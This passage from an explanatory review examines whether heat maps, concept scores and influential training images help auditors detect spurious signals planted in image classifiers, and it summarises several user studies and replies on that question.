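The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on the network's answer for a test image $x_t$. It estimates how the loss on $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted for more:

$$I(x_t,x_i) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

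$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a picture of an empty feeder, the most influential training images might show hummingbirds at feeders. The calculation takes a lot of computing for a large network, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

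Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures that each compare two explanations. For heat maps, they used a standard index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad on the dog breeds.

| Measure | Explanations compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Flawed network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.76 | 0.30 |
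| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Flawed and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Flawed and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The maps mark a tag whether or not the network relies on it. For tagged photographs, a normal network's map resembled the ideal "tag only" map almost as closely (0.73) as the flawed network's map did (0.76).

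The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the signal is absent, but a similarity of 0.41 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps looked rather different. That difference alone doesn't warn an auditor, because an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and two normal networks might differ just as much.

Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but did not reveal the blur even when they tested for it by name. The scores gave no false positives. When the researchers looked only at ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not distinguish the flawed networks from the normal ones.

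The influential training images could mislead an auditor. When the network was flawed, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged test image also had tags. But all the tagged training images belonged to one class, so the top-ranked images also matched the test image's class more often. An auditor who didn't know about the tag could take those class matches as a sign of a good network.

### Would you deploy this classifier?

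For the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the classifier's predictions. These are the median ratings:

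| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, flawed network | Informed, normal network | Informed, flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who were not told about the signal did not reject the flawed network, whichever explanation they saw. Among participants who were told, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the signal.

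The explanations did affect people's ratings, though not enough to make them reject the flawed network. Uninformed participants gave it a 3 with each explanation and a 4 without any, and these differences were statistically significant. With heat maps or concept scores, they also rated the flawed network a point below the normal one, and they seem to have had some doubts about it. The influential images lowered the normal network's rating as well, so they may only have made people more doubtful in general.

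Concept scores may also have been less successful than they appear. Informing participants lowered the median by one point for both networks, from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2, so the gap between the networks stayed the same. The information may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling a flawed network from a normal one, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether this happened.

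The study also does not show that specialists would fail. The paper calls its participants practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* casts more doubt on concept-based explanations. In this 2022 study, 240 people tried to identify which attributes a deliberately biased network used to classify synthetic images. Those who only compared images with the network's predictions did better than those who had concept-based explanations. Predictions alone were the least useful in Adebayo and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed. Looking for relevant attributes directs attention to the images in a way that giving an overall rating does not.

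### Why the flaw stays hidden

All three kinds of explanation depend on a choice that an auditor who doesn't know about the bias has no reason to make. A heat map can show the tag only if the auditor picks a tagged image and asks about the class the tag was planted in. A concept score for tags exists only if someone thinks to test tags as a concept. The influential images help only if the auditor starts from a tagged image and notices what the others share with it. When the image has no tag, the explanation shows paws, ears or finger joints and looks normal.

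Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples they tried. The approach did not work for stripes or blur.

Blur is hard to confirm even for an auditor who suspects it, because it isn't a separate object that a map can highlight. If the whole background lit up, the network might be responding to the blur, the colour or the grass. Similarly, if a cat's fur lit up, the network might be responding to its shade or to some other feature of the cat.

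For many natural biases, coming across the signal is easier than interpreting it. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a whole feeder, so a random sample of ten would include at least one feeder about 80% of the time. The auditor would then have to judge whether a bright patch on the feeder indicates a bias.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that it may mean very little. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. In the third, no training image had a watermark. The AUC of the networks from the first condition fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative, which shows that they relied on it.

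The heat maps hardly reflected this. With five common attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

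Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high numbers. The images and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but three of the five methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. One of the three did so only for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Those maps evidently depended on how a computer stores brightness. The study did not test Grad-CAM, and Neuhaus and colleagues did not rely on heat maps alone, so their findings don't depend on this result.

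A misleading explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people given uninformative explanations became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

### Is the information there after all?

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the human auditor with a trained classifier, here called the detector. The detector receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether the network that produced it is flawed. If it does better than guessing, the explanations must contain some information about the flaw.

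The planted artefact was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. For each artefact, 100 flawed and 100 clean networks were trained to recognise simple shapes. The detector was trained on the explanations of 70 flawed and 70 clean networks, then tested on the other 60 with new pictures.

The theory behind the score measures how different the two groups of explanations are. If the detector is as good as possible, its average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, is

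$$L = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{flawed}}, E_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions of explanations are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used the detector's accuracy as the score instead.

The table gives this accuracy, in percent, for the pictures that should be hardest, which neither contain the artefact nor belong to the class it was planted in. Guessing gives 50%. 3dshapes resembles dSprites but shows three-dimensional shapes instead of flat ones.

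| Pictures | Artefact | Heat maps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 59.0 | 86.0 | 57.8 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 68.9 | 82.9 | 59.6 |
| dSprites | Noise | 61.0 | 70.7 | 65.2 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.7 | 84.4 | 63.6 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.4 | 64.5 | 56.6 |

The flaw was detectable from heat maps of the solid shapes almost every time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would have helped a person notice it.

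They also found a weakness in the earlier measures. In a test with invented explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure and ideal heat maps scored 0.991, so the measure could not distinguish the two. The detector's accuracy did differ between them, at 82% for ideal maps and 51% for noise. This is a good reason to give Adebayo and colleagues' similarity figures less weight than their user study.

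Cardozo and colleagues tested no people, so their reply does not overturn the user study. They also use the word "unknown" loosely. Nobody described the artefact to the detector, but it learned from 70 networks with the same artefact, each labelled as flawed. An auditor with one downloaded classifier has no such labelled examples. A stricter test would train the detector on networks that relied on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognised networks that relied on noise.

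It is also unclear what the detector had learned to recognise. On pictures from other classes that lacked the artefact, it did no better than guessing when given the invented ideal heat maps, because an ideal explanation of such a picture shows only the shape. It did better with the real maps, so it must have used some other difference between the two groups of networks. That difference may have been a side effect of their different training images, from which we can learn little about how a network reaches its answers.

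### People who do not object to the background

User studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with Adebayo and colleagues. In *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025), 40 people compared heat maps from a fair face-recognition network with maps from a biased one. The biased networks were trained on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the dark-skinned faces were restricted, participants picked the fair network 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the light-skinned faces were restricted, they picked the biased network 58.1% of the time. This preference was statistically significant, but the test appears to treat repeated choices by one person as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and Clark and colleagues included two versions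 of that method among the five they tested.

Another obstacle is that people may see what a classifier relies on and not mind. Müller and Klausing (2026) studied this in *When more precision is worse*. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Each verdict was explained with five more photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was using the background.

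Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave the AI higher ratings for using relevant features but did not give it lower ratings for using the background. The small difference in the last row is not statistically significant. An instruction video had warned them that the AI might fail elsewhere if the photographs were too similar. Even so, only 5 of the 59 participants rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the photographs showed the wrong distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they were most lenient when the AI seemed to be using the background instead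 of the most important evidence.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged each feature by whether it matters for danger, and so ignored the background. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and the AI was not real. But the repetition was much easier to notice than it would be in practice, where the photographs might share only sunny weather or a rural setting. In the earlier *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), Müller found that people preferred explanations that closely matched the original picture, and that they did not distinguish useful generalisations from errors.

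### Planted signals and natural biases

A planted signal allows a fair test because researchers know what the network relies on and can train a normal network for comparison. For an ImageNet classifier that depends on feeders, nobody has an otherwise identical version without that dependence.

Planted signals are probably easier to notice than natural biases. A hospital tag looks out of place on a photograph of a dog, and anyone who realises that the network uses it will call it a fault. A feeder beside a hummingbird looks natural, and so does a bed in a bedroom. People who fail to notice a tag will probably not notice a feeder either, and Müller and Klausing's results suggest that some would not object to the feeder even if they noticed it.

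Natural biases are also more numerous. Each flawed network in Adebayo and colleagues' study had one planted signal, whereas in an example from Carnemolla and colleagues, a robust ImageNet network's five most active features for "dog sled" are all labeled spurious in Salient ImageNet. An auditor has more chances to find one, but may also come to see snow and harnesses as part of what a dog sled is.

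Adebayo and colleagues' dog classifier is fairly close to an ImageNet classifier, since ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds. None of these studies used a Places365 classifier, and the planted tag seems a particularly poor substitute for the biases of one. A heat map that covers the beds in a bedroom looks exactly as it should, even if the network's confidence falls when there are two beds. The blur is probably a better comparison because, like the number of beds, it is a property of a region, and a heat map can mark the region without showing which property matters.

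The most encouraging result concerns a bias that nobody planted. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that breaks down CLIP's answer into named components, such as "woman". The participants could also change a component's activation from $a$ to

$$a' = a\,(1+m), \qquad -1 \le m \le 1$$

and see how the answer changed. Setting $m$ to −1 switches the component off.

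Nobody told the eight participants what was wrong with CLIP. All eight noticed that its predictions shifted towards lower-status jobs, for example from doctor to nurse, when a woman replaced a man in the picture. Seven also noticed that text laid over a picture overrode what the picture showed. Six said they based their trust more on how the model responded to their changes than on whether the explanation sounded plausible.

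However, the researchers had already done much of the searching for the participants. Each task came with two selected cases and their true labels, so participants could see that something had gone wrong, and the relevant component already had a readable name. The study had no control group working without the tool, and most specialists would think to check for gender bias. All eight participants, including some who had not identified the problem, corrected both errors by changing components.
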